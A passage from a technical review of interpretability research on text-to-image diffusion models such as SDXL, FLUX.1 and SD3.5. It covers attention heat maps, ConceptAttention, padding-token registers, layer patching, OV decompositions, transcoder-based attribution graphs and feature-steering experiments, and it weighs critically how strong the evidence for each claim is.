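In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) separate the cross-attention calculation into two parts. The query-key (QK) part determines how much each token affects each image position, and the output-value (OV) part determines what the token adds there. The attention weights change as the image forms, while the OV matrices stay the same. Both parts depend on the same token vectors, so changing a word usually changes the results of both.

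### Joint attention in FLUX

In FLUX.1, text tokens also have queries, and image tokens also have keys and values. With $p$ for prompt tokens and $x$ for image tokens, a head in a double-stream block computes

$$\begin{pmatrix} O_p \\ O_x \end{pmatrix} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\begin{pmatrix} Q_p \\ Q_x \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} K_p \\ K_x \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\right)\begin{pmatrix} V_p \\ V_x \end{pmatrix}$$

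For a 512×512-pixel image, FLUX's attention weights form a table with 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns. The part with image queries and text keys corresponds to SDXL's cross-attention, but in FLUX each full row sums to 1 over text and image tokens together. A patch can therefore put nearly all its weight on other patches and take almost nothing from the prompt.

The part with text queries and image keys, which has no counterpart in SDXL, lets the text tokens take in information about the picture.

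### Heat maps for single words

To make a heat map for "fox", a researcher takes the weight on that token at every image position and arranges the weights as a grid. Tang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DAAM, in 2022. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as aggregating attention to estimate which parts of the image each word relates to. The usual sum runs over layers $\ell$, denoising steps $t$ and heads $h$, after resizing the grids to a common size:

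$$M_w = \sum_{\ell,\,t,\,h} \text{resize}\big(A^{(\ell,t,h)}_{\cdot\,w}\big)$$

*BiasMap* (2025) uses a related method, OVAM, to make attention maps for words that are not in the prompt. OVAM computes keys for the new word and compares them with the queries from the original generation. This works in U-Net models because their text vectors don't depend on the image.

Prompt-to-Prompt, which Hertz and colleagues published in the same year as DAAM, uses attention weights to edit images. It generates an image from one prompt, then runs a changed prompt from the same noise while reusing attention weights from the first run. The attention values come from the new words, so a dog can replace the fox in the same place. The layout survives the edit, which is causal evidence that the weights influence where things go.

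A heat map by itself is weaker evidence. *Attention Frequency Modulation* (2026) points out that the weights at each position form a probability distribution over the tokens. A high weight on "fox" may therefore only mean that no other token matched better. The map also leaves out the value vectors. Suppose that in the example above "fox" adds a vector of length 0.5 at full weight and "red" adds one of length 3. With the weights from that example, "fox" adds a vector of length 0.33 and "red" adds one of length 0.73, even though "fox" has the higher weight.

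The text encoder mixes information between words before the diffusion model applies attention, so the vector for "fox" may already contain information about "red". Later layers may not use what an attention head adds, or may cancel it. An attention heat map therefore shows where information from a token could enter the image, but not what that information is or whether the image depends on it.

### ConceptAttention

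In FLUX, adding a word to the prompt to get its heat map would change the picture. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, avoid this with extra tokens that have no effect on the image. The procedure is as follows:

1. T5 encodes each concept, such as "dog", "grass" or "sky", as a single token.
2. In every double-stream block, the concepts get queries, keys and values from the matrices for text. They attend to the image tokens and to one another, but the image and prompt tokens ignore them.
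3. The block updates each concept in a residual stream of its own, using the same MLP and modulation as for the prompt.
4. At each patch, the method takes the dot product of the patch's attention output with that of each concept, and applies a softmax over the concepts.

The last step compares the patch's attention output with the concept's, rather than a query with a key. Helbling and colleagues average the maps over the last ten double-stream blocks.

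They tested the maps on photographs in which people had outlined the objects, adding noise to each photograph and running FLUX.1 schnell on it. The scores are mean IoU in per cent. DINO is a vision model without text input, and TextSpan is a method for interpreting CLIP.

| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | – |
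| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Cross-attention weights | FLUX.1 schnell | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| DINO attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 schnell | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

ConceptAttention's advantage over attention weights is largest on pictures that contain several classes, where heat maps must separate the regions that match different words. It leads DINO by less than two points on ImageNet-Segmentation, where most pictures show one central object.

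Most of the performance depends on the concepts taking in information from the image. The score on ImageNet-Segmentation was 71.0 when the concepts attended to both the image and one another, 62.0 when they attended only to the image, and 34.9 when they attended only to one another. A moderate amount of noise gave better maps than very little, and later blocks gave better maps than earlier ones.

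These results show that FLUX's image tokens contain good information about where things are, but not that a prompt word put it there, since the test pictures are photographs and the concept tokens can't influence the image. A ConceptAttention map is therefore closer to the model's segmentation of the image than to a record of the prompt's effect on it.

### What the text encoder passes on

The text encoder computes the token vectors over many layers. Diffusion Lens (Toker et al., 2024) makes the intermediate stages visible by having the diffusion model generate images from the output of earlier layers. Scenes with several objects took more layers to form than simple scenes, and uncommon concepts took more layers than common ones. An object missing from one of these images may still be present in the intermediate vectors, in a form that the diffusion model never learned to use.

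Some of the vectors come from padding tokens rather than words, because the text encoder needs input of a fixed length and the software fills the unused positions. In FLUX.1, a prompt of 12 tokens leaves 500 of the 512 positions for padding. Language models mask these positions, but image models usually don't, so padding tokens have keys and values and get a share of the attention.

*Padding Tone* (2025) examines whether this padding matters. In one experiment, the researchers replaced part of the text encoder's output with vectors from a prompt that consisted only of padding. They generated ten images for each of 500 prompts and compared them with the normal images using KID, a distance between sets of images. For FLUX, keeping only the vectors of the real words gave a KID of 0.01, while keeping only those of the padding gave 14.52. T5's padding vectors therefore contain almost nothing about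 the prompt. But in LLaMA-UNet, a model whose text encoder had been adapted to image generation, the padding alone gave images closer to the originals (0.48) than the words alone did (7.37).

The second experiment, which made the replacement before every attention block at every denoising step, showed that padding tokens carry meaningful information during denoising in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, while SDXL does not use them. The difference comes from the architectures. A padding vector that starts out empty stays empty in SDXL, but the joint attention in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 can write information about the picture into it, which image tokens can take up later. Researchers call tokens used this way registers. In FLUX, many padding tokens have high attention weights at the main objects, and images generated without padding often lack key details.

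### Which layers carry the prompt's content

To find out which layers matter, researchers copy activations from one run into another. Basu and colleagues did this for U-Net models in 2023 and 2024. They first traced where the text encoder and the U-Net store visual attributes, then looked for a small share of layers with strong control over objects, style or factual knowledge, according to *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Stable Flow* (2025) identified "vital" layers in diffusion transformers and used them for editing.

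Chen and colleagues studied gender and race in pictures of people at work. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the demographic attribute, and generated both pictures from the same noise. They then repeated the first run, replacing the image tokens' output at one layer with that of the second run, during the early steps only. The score of layer $l$ measures how close the result comes to the second picture:

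$$C(l) = 1 - \text{LPIPS}\big(\text{patched picture},\ \text{second picture}\big)$$

In Stable Diffusion 3, the highest-scoring layers were 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. In FLUX.1 dev, the score peaked sharply at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 of 57. If the FLUX.1 layers are also counted from zero, layer 18 is the block that Surkov et al. and Shabalin et al. chose for their SAEs.

Chen and colleagues then examined the attention at these layers. They multiplied the attention weight on the attribute word by the length of its value vector, which corrects for one weakness of heat maps. In FLUX.1 dev, the signal was strongest at layer 18. Attention between image tokens was spread widely over the picture at layers 2 and 54, and they associate the spread at layer 2 with forming a rough structure.

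To test the selection, they learned a steering vector for each chosen layer and added the vectors to the image tokens, aiming for a balanced mix of people. The fairness score is 0 if all the pictures show one group and 1 if all groups are equally common. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3:

| Layers steered | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
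| Bottom layers | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.310 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Highest-scoring layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

Intervening on the selected layers works best, but random layers achieve 65% to 72% of that improvement. This suggests that many layers would work, though some are more effective than others. Chen and colleagues take the experiment as confirmation of a stronger claim, that control is concentrated in a few layers, which the result fits less well.

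The best place to intervene may also depend on the prompt. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit for running localisation, steering and SAE experiments on different diffusion models through one interface. They used about 1,000 example prompts to train small modules that add spectacles by changing SDXL Turbo's cross-attention activations. Changing the downward path worked for a picture of Simba, while changing the upward path worked best for Jack Sparrow, although that picture's CLIP similarity to the prompt fell from 0.32 to 0.25. These are only a handful of examples, but we would not see this pattern if the same layer controlled spectacles for every prompt.

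Chen and colleagues also found evidence that the image influences the text tokens. In Stable Diffusion 3, they compared the text tokens for a neutral prompt, such as an occupation, with those for the same prompt plus a stereotypical or counter-stereotypical attribute. Early in generation, the neutral tokens became more similar to the stereotypical ones. When the researchers steered the image tokens away from the stereotype, the text tokens moved away from it too. The steering experiment is more convincing than the comparison, because text tokens can receive information about the image only through joint attention.

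### What the heads carry

Individual heads can also differ in the visual concepts they respond to. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024) measured this in a Stable Diffusion model with 128 cross-attention heads. Across 2,100 generated images, the researchers recorded which concept from a list was most relevant at each head during each of the 50 generation steps. This gives every concept a vector with one number per head. Strengthening the heads associated with a concept reduced misreadings of ambiguous words.

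Bae and colleagues look inside the heads. They decompose each head's OV matrix by singular value decomposition into a sum of simple components:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component responds to one direction in the text vectors, $u_i$, and writes one direction into the image, $v_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. To find the components for Van Gogh's style, they average the token vectors of "a mountain" and of "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and compare the two averages, $\bar{c}_{\text{base}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{concept}}$:

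$$\text{score}_i = \sigma_i\,\big|\langle \bar{c}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{c}_{\text{base}},\ u_i\rangle\big|$$

The method ranks the components of all heads together and scales the highest-scoring ones up or down. The score does not include attention weights, so it covers what a heat map leaves out, but a component can score highly in a head that puts little weight on the relevant words.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15% to 20% of components eliminated the tested concepts, while removing more than 30% could damage the whole image. When Bae and colleagues kept only the selected components, the style components produced brushwork without a scene and the neon light components produced glowing outlines, but the nudity components produced complete human figures. Van Gogh and Monet shared more components than most pairs of concepts did.

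They then removed the top 20% for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested prompts written to get around such filters. On P4D, one collection of these prompts, the share of images with detected nudity fell from 69.8% to 18.5%. SLD-Strong, an existing method that guides generation away from unwanted content, lowered it further, to 11.7%.

The interventions show that the selected components matter for the concept. They are weaker evidence that a concept occupies a small, separate part of the network, since a fifth of all components is a large share and Bae and colleagues report no comparison with a randomly chosen fifth. A follow-up, *Not All Steps Matter* (2026), uses the same decomposition but adapts the removal to the denoising step. It does this because the attention weights change between steps, even though the OV matrices don't.

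### When attention and interventions disagree

At layer 26 of FLUX.1 dev, copying the layer's output strongly affected the person's gender or race, yet Chen and colleagues found relatively weak attention there, both to the attribute word and between image tokens. The copying result suggests that the layer's output contains the attribute, but the weak attention suggests that little information enters from the word at this layer. Earlier layers could have supplied the attribute. Chen and colleagues suspect that the MLPs process it around this depth, which they could test by copying the attention and MLP outputs separately.

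*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper conflict in Qwen-Image, which uses joint attention like FLUX but a language model as its text encoder. The encoder receives the prompt in chat format, so five formatting tokens follow the prompt's words. On a benchmark of short prompts, 19% of the image tokens' attention goes to these five tokens and less than 5% to all the prompt's words combined.

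At the start, the formatting tokens contain hardly anything about the picture. When Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, the images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals. The tokens become important later, after they attend to the image. When they were stopped from doing so in the first two blocks, the requested apple disappeared, but stopping them from attending to the words had little effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the words act on the image in the first block, that the formatting tokens receive information about the object from the image in the second, and that later layers get this information from those tokens.

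They also copied heads from a run for "a banana" into a run for "an apple". When they started with the heads that attend least to the prompt's words, copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough to produce a proper banana. Copying never produced one when they started with the heads that attend most to those words, so anyone using a heat map to choose heads would have chosen the wrong ones.

Li and colleagues call the heads with the most attention to the words "causally inert", a stronger claim than their experiments support. Copying those heads pulled the picture towards the portrait of a person that the model generates without a prompt. Switching off a quarter of all heads, chosen by this ranking, lowered accuracy on the benchmark only from 76.1% to 74.7%, but it also lowered a human preference score from 9.56 to 8.76, and the researchers left the heads on for the first 20% of the steps.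 The copying also doesn't isolate the formatting tokens, because the heads that attend little to the prompt include many that connect image tokens. Copying those heads brings in information from a picture that already contains a banana.

The attention weights are evidence of where image tokens gather information, and the copying is evidence of which heads can change the object. FLUX.1 has no formatting tokens, but its padding tokens may play a similar role.

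### Colours on the wrong object

A model given the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball" may draw a blue cube and a red ball. Every word has affected the image, but the model has given the colours to the wrong objects.

The attention formula doesn't prevent this. A head computes a patch's score for "red" from the patch's query and the key for "red", so the patch's score for "cube" has no effect on it. The text encoder has to connect the two words by adding information about the cube to the vector for "red" or about red to the vector for "cube". If it does this only weakly, "red" may match patches of both objects about equally well, and its heat map will cover both.

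Helbling and colleagues cite two methods, Attend-and-Excite (2023) and CONFORM (2024), that intervene on cross-attention maps in U-Net models so that attributes go to the correct objects. The success of these methods shows that attention weights affect which object gets which colour. It doesn't show that the original error was in the weights, because changing them might compensate for poor text vectors. Wrong weights might also be both a cause and a result of errors in the image. Queries are computed from the partly formed image, so a ball that has already turned slightly red will probably match "red" better in the next layer.

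One could distinguish between these explanations by encoding "a red cube" and "a blue ball" separately and inserting the resulting vectors into the full prompt. If the colours then came out right, the fault would lie mainly with the text encoder. Comparing heat maps from the first step, before the picture has any colour, would help show whether the attention weights were wrong from the start.

Misplacing objects relative to each other is a related failure, and it has a more precise explanation, though in a much smaller model. In *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, Li and Wang studied how a transformer with 36 cross-attention heads follows phrases about relative position. Two early heads turn the relation word into a directional pattern over the image grid and write it into the residual stream. Switching off one of them reduced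 placement accuracy from 0.84 to 0.35. The model worked on about 1,000 artificial prompts, so it is unclear whether SDXL or FLUX has heads this specialised. Models can also leave out a requested object, and *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* reports that strengthening the heads for the missing concept made this less common.

In FLUX, a wrong colour has more ways to spread. Once the ball has started to turn red, joint attention can carry that information into the text tokens and from there to other patches. A heat map of the image's attention to "red" would miss the first step, from the image to the text tokens. The attribution graphs that Mazur and colleagues built for FLUX.1 can trace effects from text to image and reveal colours that the model adds by default.

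## How features activate and suppress one another in FLUX

An attribution graph shows how much each earlier feature raised or lowered the activation of one feature at one position and one denoising step. Mazur and colleagues built such graphs for FLUX.1 schnell. If the model generates a red stop sign from a prompt for a white one, the graph of a feature for red regions can show which parts of the prompt raised that feature's activation and which lowered it.

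SAEs alone don't provide this, because the MLP's nonlinear function lies between the features of one SAE and those of the next. For example, if an MLP neuron exceeds its threshold only when both fur and orange are present, the effect of a fur feature on a later fox feature depends on how much orange is present.

### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder imitates the whole MLP. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

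$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x' + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x'$ is the input after a learned scale and shift for the denoising step, as in TIDE. Each feature has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines what activates it, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction. The only nonlinearity left is the ReLU, which acts on each feature separately. Therefore, if no attention layer lies between two features, the earlier one's influence on the later one is a fixed dot product between the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder row.

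Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in the first 16 of FLUX.1 schnell's 19 double-stream blocks. Each has 49,152 features and about 304 million parameters. Together they have 9.7 billion parameters, close to the transformer's 12 billion. The training data came from four-step generations using prompts by Midjourney users. The loss combines the squared error, relative to the variance of the MLP's output, with a penalty on the sum of the activations.

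Mazur and colleagues tested whether transcoders are less accurate than SAEs at reconstructing an MLP's output. They trained both on blocks 6, 12 and 18 with the same architecture, data and timestep conditioning. The only difference was that the SAE received the MLP's output and the transcoder received the MLP's input. With the same number of active features, the transcoders had similar or slightly lower error in both streams, even though predicting the output from the input is harder than reconstructing it from itself.

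The image stream is harder to approximate than the text stream. By the end of training, the image transcoders left 4% to 30% of the variance unexplained and had 82 to 605 active features per token. The text transcoders left 0.1% to 1.1% unexplained and had 23 to 394 active features per token. Mazur and colleagues attribute the difference to the text MLPs changing their input less. Another possible reason is that most text positions contain padding, so the average error may be a poor measure of how well a transcoder handles words.

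Conditioning the transcoders on the denoising step made no real difference in the image stream. In the text stream, removing it doubled the error in block 6. In block 12, the transcoder without it needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs at once, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

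### Why the contributions add up exactly

Even with transcoders in place, the network isn't a simple sum, because LayerNorm divides each activation by its own standard deviation and attention weights depend on the prompt and the partly formed picture. Mazur and colleagues run the model once and record the divisors and attention weights at the chosen step. They then treat these as constants and add each transcoder's error back as another constant. On this input, the modified network gives the same output as FLUX, apart from rounding.

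With these quantities fixed, the target feature's preactivation $h_j$, its value before the ReLU, is a sum over its sources:

$$h_j = b_j + \sum_i A_{i \to j}, \qquad A_{i \to j} = z_i\,w_{i \to j}, \qquad w_{i \to j} = (u_j \odot g_i)^{\top} f_i$$

Each earlier feature $i$ has an activation $z_i$, a decoder direction $f_i$ and a gate $g_i$ that scales its MLP's output. The vector $u_j$ is the gradient of $h_j$ with respect to the residual stream just after feature $i$'s block. The product $w_{i \to j}$ is called a virtual weight because no single parameter in FLUX holds it. The constant $b_j$ collects the biases. The transcoder errors and the embeddings of the prompt and the noisy latent also contribute to $h_j$, and their contributions are calculated with the same gradient.

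Here is an example with invented numbers. The prompt is "a white stop sign", and the target is a feature for red at a patch of the sign:

| Earlier feature | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop sign" | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| red objects | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "white" | 5 | −0.4 | −2.0 |

The contributions sum to 1.8. With a constant of −0.5, the preactivation is 1.3, so the red feature is active despite the word "white". If the activation of "white" rose to 9, its contribution would be −3.6, the preactivation would fall to −0.3, and the ReLU would switch the red feature off. This assumes the attention weights and divisors stay the same, but a stronger "white" might well change them.

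Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what a patch received from the token "stop sign", but not why the patch attended to that token. Attention is joint, so edges can run from text to image and from image to text.

This method comes from work on language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same product of activation and weight to Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as input but generates text.

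### Building and pruning a graph

One backward pass through the modified network gives all the contributions to the target. But each source has its own sources, and there are far too many to trace them all. Mazur and colleagues trace the 50 sources with the most influence on the target, update the ranking, and repeat until they have used 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU. They combine the contributions of the features they never reach into a separate kind of error.

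For a target in the image stream, the graph has a median of 10,356 vertices and 1.4 million edges. Merging all positions of the same feature reduces this to 900 vertices and about 273,000 edges. Merging can hide the fact that a feature raises the target at one patch and lowers it at another, so the method keeps a map of where each feature was active. Pruning then keeps the features that account for 80% of the influence in each stream and the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. That leaves 310 vertices and about 16,000 edges, which is still too much to read in full, so the researchers examined 50 to 100 vertices per graph and grouped similar features by hand.

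Pruned graphs explain features in the text stream better than features in the image stream. Earlier features account for 84% of the preactivation that the method sets out to explain for text features, but only 46% for image features. For image features, another 30% comes from errors and 12% from input embeddings, and the rest is lost when the method drops small contributions. Any account of why an image feature was active is therefore about half complete, and the missing half may include influences that would change the explanation.

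The sum is exact only for the modified network, so Mazur and colleagues also tested the graphs on the original network. For each of 86 targets, they took 30 influential features, removed them one at a time and measured how much the others changed. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets. A related test on a language model gave an average of 0.72. The strongest influences were the most predictable, but pairs with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in actual effect. The test compares only the sizes of the changes, so the evidence that a feature with a negative edge suppresses its target has to come from the individual interventions.

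### What the features represent at different depths

Mazur and colleagues examined the images and prompts that most strongly activate the features of blocks 6, 12 and 18. In block 6, image features respond to simple properties such as vertical edges, thin cables, red objects or the boundary between a red and a blue-green region. Colour features peak in the first two denoising steps, and edge and grid features peak in the last two.

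Block 12 has features for bicycles, cat eyes, beards and hands gripping an object. Other features in the block respond to reflections, cast shadows or the line between light and shadow, whatever object causes them. Block 18 has features for the surface objects stand on and for the right-hand outline of the main object. The surface feature is most active at the first step, when the picture is still mostly noise.

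The text stream develops differently. In block 6, almost every feature the researchers examined matched a word or phrase, such as "crochet teddy bear". Block 12 has a feature for people's names and another for phrases such as "several different kites". By block 18, most of the features they displayed respond to the token that marks the end of the prompt, and few respond to content. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the image stream has taken over the content by then and that the text stream uses these positions to collect global information. This would fit the finding in *Padding Tone* that FLUX uses padding tokens as registers.

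The 256 features shown from each dictionary of 49,152 were chosen for their strong peaks on particular prompts. This selection favours features that are easy to name, so the share of nameable features is probably lower in the whole dictionary.

### Influence moves from the text stream to the image stream

The graphs also give a measure of how long the prompt matters. Mazur and colleagues chose 20 pairs of a prompt and an image-stream feature and traced each feature at all four denoising steps. For each graph, they added up the absolute contributions on all edges and calculated the share that started in the text stream. They repeated this on FLUX.1 dev and SD3.5-medium, the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, at matching noise levels. These are the text stream's average shares:

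| Noise level | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | SD3.5-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first step) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| about 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| about 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| about 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

In FLUX.1 schnell, most of the change happens between the first step and the second. Edges between the streams also fall from 14.9% to 2.0% of all edges. The text stream's high starting share is partly expected, because the image stream begins with noise. That share also includes edges between text features, so it doesn't mean that 90% of an image feature's activation comes directly from words.

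SD3.5-medium changes in the same direction, but the text remains influential for longer. Much of this influence comes directly from the text embeddings rather than through text features. At the lowest noise level, this direct path still accounts for 17.2% of the attribution, compared with about 1% in both FLUX models. SD3.5-medium also uses classifier-free guidance, and its graphs cover only the pass with the prompt.

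An intervention supports the result for FLUX.1 schnell. On 12 prompts with three seeds each, Mazur and colleagues reversed a group of text features for "cat" during either the first two steps or the last two. The early intervention removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, and the late one removed it from none. In most cases, the cat didn't return after the early intervention, even though the features were back to normal for the last two steps and the prompt still specified a cat. This agrees with what Tinaz and colleagues found for layout in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

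### How the case studies were made

In these experiments, Mazur and colleagues scaled features by a factor $\alpha$ at every position, and usually at every step. To suppress features, they mostly used factors between −10 and −80, which reverse a feature's contribution and make it many times larger. Scaling this extreme can show what a feature is able to do, but is poor evidence of how much it does at its normal strength. The effects also pass through the remaining double-stream blocks and the 38 single-stream blocks, which the graphs don't model.

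The cases came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. The researchers say they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, not because the intervention later worked. The cases still aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often a graph leads to a correct prediction.

To reduce bias, annotators compared each changed picture with the original without knowing which intervention had produced it. Three people labelled five of the ten experiments, and one person labelled the other five. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then relabelled all ten. Its labels gave the same direction for every comparison, but the sizes of a few effects differed considerably.

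### Concept features and context features

For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the graph of a text feature for baseball bats includes two groups of features. Concept features are active on the words "baseball bat". Context features are active on related words such as "batter", "hand" and "glove". They contribute to the concept but aren't active on its name, so a search limited to features active on "baseball bat" would miss them.

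Mazur and colleagues suppressed five features from each group at $\alpha = -15$, using 16 prompts with three seeds each. Suppressing the concept features made the model replace or remove the bat in 45.8% of pictures, for example by drawing a ball. Suppressing the context features did this in only 6.3%. In 87.5%, it produced an object that kept the bat's shape but no longer looked like a baseball bat, typically a plain wooden stick. Suppressing the concept features produced such an object in 27.1%. Suppressing both groups left a recognisable bat in 2.1%.

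The vision-language model classified many of the sticks as clear baseball bats. By its labels, the context features had their effect in 37.5% of pictures rather than 87.5%, which is still more often than the concept features did. The two groups probably have different effects, but the size of the difference depends on how closely a stick must resemble a baseball bat to count as one.

The same context features can change the meaning of an ambiguous prompt. For "a bat", features for both the animal and the sport were active in the graph, even though FLUX.1 schnell drew the animal on all five seeds. On a larger set of prompts, amplifying the baseball features by a factor of 30 produced a baseball scene in 33% of pictures, and a factor of 100 produced one in 70%.

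Graphs can also help choose between similar features. Block 12 has a feature for reflections whose strongest source, by a factor of ten, is another reflection feature in block 11. Mazur and colleagues expected the earlier feature to be the more specific one. Suppressing it weakened or removed the reflection in 44 pictures, and the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of them, compared with 18 of 48 for the later feature. Suppressing two block 11 features with weak edges changed none of 85 pictures, so the result isn't just an effect of changing something in that block. The effect was again smaller in the vision-language model's ratings, with the reflection gone or weakened in only 16 pictures for the earlier feature instead of 44.

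For watercolour style, the graph contains features for steam and clouds, bright mixed colours, light haze and pastel shades, but none for the picture's subject. Strengthening or weakening these features together changed the style of a painted cat without changing the cat. Nobody rated the results blind, so this experiment is only an illustration.

### A dog feature that holds down cats

In the graph of an image feature for cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature in block 7 with many negative edges. It is most active on the word "dog". Their hypothesis is that it keeps cat features inactive when the prompt asks for a dog. They tested this on 12 scenes, each with a dog version and a cat version of the prompt, and three seeds:

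| Prompt | Features changed | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat features | −60 | cat gone in 88.9% |
| Dog | suppressor | −60 | cat appears in 0% |
| Dog | dog features | −60 | dog gone in 80.6%, cat appears in 2.8% |
| Dog | dog features and suppressor | −20 and −30 | cat appears in 36.1% |

Removing the dog features alone almost never produced a cat, and neither did reversing the suppressor alone. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36 pictures. This suggests that the suppressor affects which animal replaces the dog.

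The experiment doesn't fully establish that the feature normally suppresses cats. The combined condition used weaker factors than the others, so it differs from them in two ways, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge. A factor of −30 also turns a negative contribution into a positive one 30 times as large, so the intervention pushes towards cats as well as stopping the suppression. A better test would set the suppressor to zero and weaken the dog features by the same amount as before. If cats still appeared more often than when only the dog features were weakened, that would show that the normal amount of suppression matters.

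Suppression may also occur in larger parts of a network. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* scores each component of a model by its contribution to a concept, which can be positive or negative, and edits the model by removing components. Unlike the edges of an attribution graph, these scores don't show how one component affects another.

### Why a white stop sign comes out red

FLUX.1 has image features for individual colours, including one in block 10 that is active on red regions of any object. This feature takes input from text-stream features for the word "red", for nearby colours such as orange, and for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes. When the prompt is "a white stop sign", features on the words "stop sign" activate the red feature and features for "white" suppress it. The effect of "stop sign" is often stronger, so the sign comes out red.

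Mazur and colleagues first tried to correct this on prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. Suppressing only the red feature gave the requested colour in fewer than half of the pictures. Suppressing it together with three text features from its graph gave the requested colour for 26 to 30 of the 30 seeds on each prompt.

Changing four features might work better than changing one however they are chosen. The next experiment therefore suppressed the red feature and three companions in each case, and varied only how the companions were chosen. One rule took the features most active on the prompt. Another took those with the largest difference from a neutral prompt. A third used co-activation, meaning that it took the features most often active together with the red feature across 48 prompts. The experiment covered eight prompts with 30 seeds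 each, at $\alpha = -80$, and one annotator judged the pictures:

| Companions chosen by | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| no companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| activation on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
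| attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's features produced the requested colour 5.4 percentage points more often than co-activation's, but this difference isn't statistically significant. They also destroyed the object less often, which is a clearer difference. They destroyed the strawberry on all 30 seeds of the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate", but failed on only about three of the other 210 pictures. A strawberry that isn't red may be hard to recognise, so suppressing everything associated with its redness removes the strawberry too.

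Even this advantage is uncertain for FLUX.1 schnell. With the vision-language model's labels, the gap in destroyed objects shrinks from 7.9 points to 2.5 and is no longer significant. The eight prompts also included the three on which the graph's features had already worked. The researchers picked the companions from the graph by hand, while the other three rules were automatic, so some of the advantage could come from the researchers' judgement.

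The evidence is stronger on the other two models. Mazur and colleagues trained new transcoders for each model and chose the features again. This table covers only pictures that were red without an intervention, and the vision-language model judged all of them. Each cell gives the share of pictures with the requested colour, then the share with a destroyed object.

| Companions chosen by | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | SD3.5-medium |
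|---|---|---|---|
| no companions | 21.6% / 0.0% | 19.3% / 2.4% | 22.2% / 0.0% |
| activation on the prompt | 52.3% / 0.0% | 19.3% / 42.2% | 36.4% / 1.0% |
| contrast with a neutral prompt | 17.1% / 82.0% | 22.9% / 77.1% | 24.2% / 63.6% |
| co-activation | 72.1% / 18.0% | 62.7% / 31.3% | 41.4% / 57.6% |
| attribution graph | 79.3% / 13.5% | 81.9% / 7.2% | 65.7% / 33.3% |

In FLUX.1 dev, the graph's features score higher on both measures by about 20 points or more. They also score higher in SD3.5-medium, but there they destroy a third of the objects. The gains on these two models are hard to explain by chance, though human annotators have not checked them.

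Colours specified in the prompt can also be hard to change. For "a red apple on a wooden table", amplifying blue features had no visible effect, and suppressing red ones mostly gave a green apple. Doing both gave a blue apple on three of five seeds. As with the dog and the cat, the intervention had to suppress the original features as well as amplify the new ones.

A colour can also end up on the wrong object. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of the blue feature contained a few weak contributions from features for red. When the researchers amplified such features on 16 prompts of this type, the blue object turned red in about a quarter of the pictures, and the surroundings turned red instead in 62.5%. Mazur and colleagues conclude that these features can cause colours to leak. A stronger test would be to suppress the same features in pictures where a colour has already leaked and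 see whether this corrects the colour.

### Numbers, negation and square wheels

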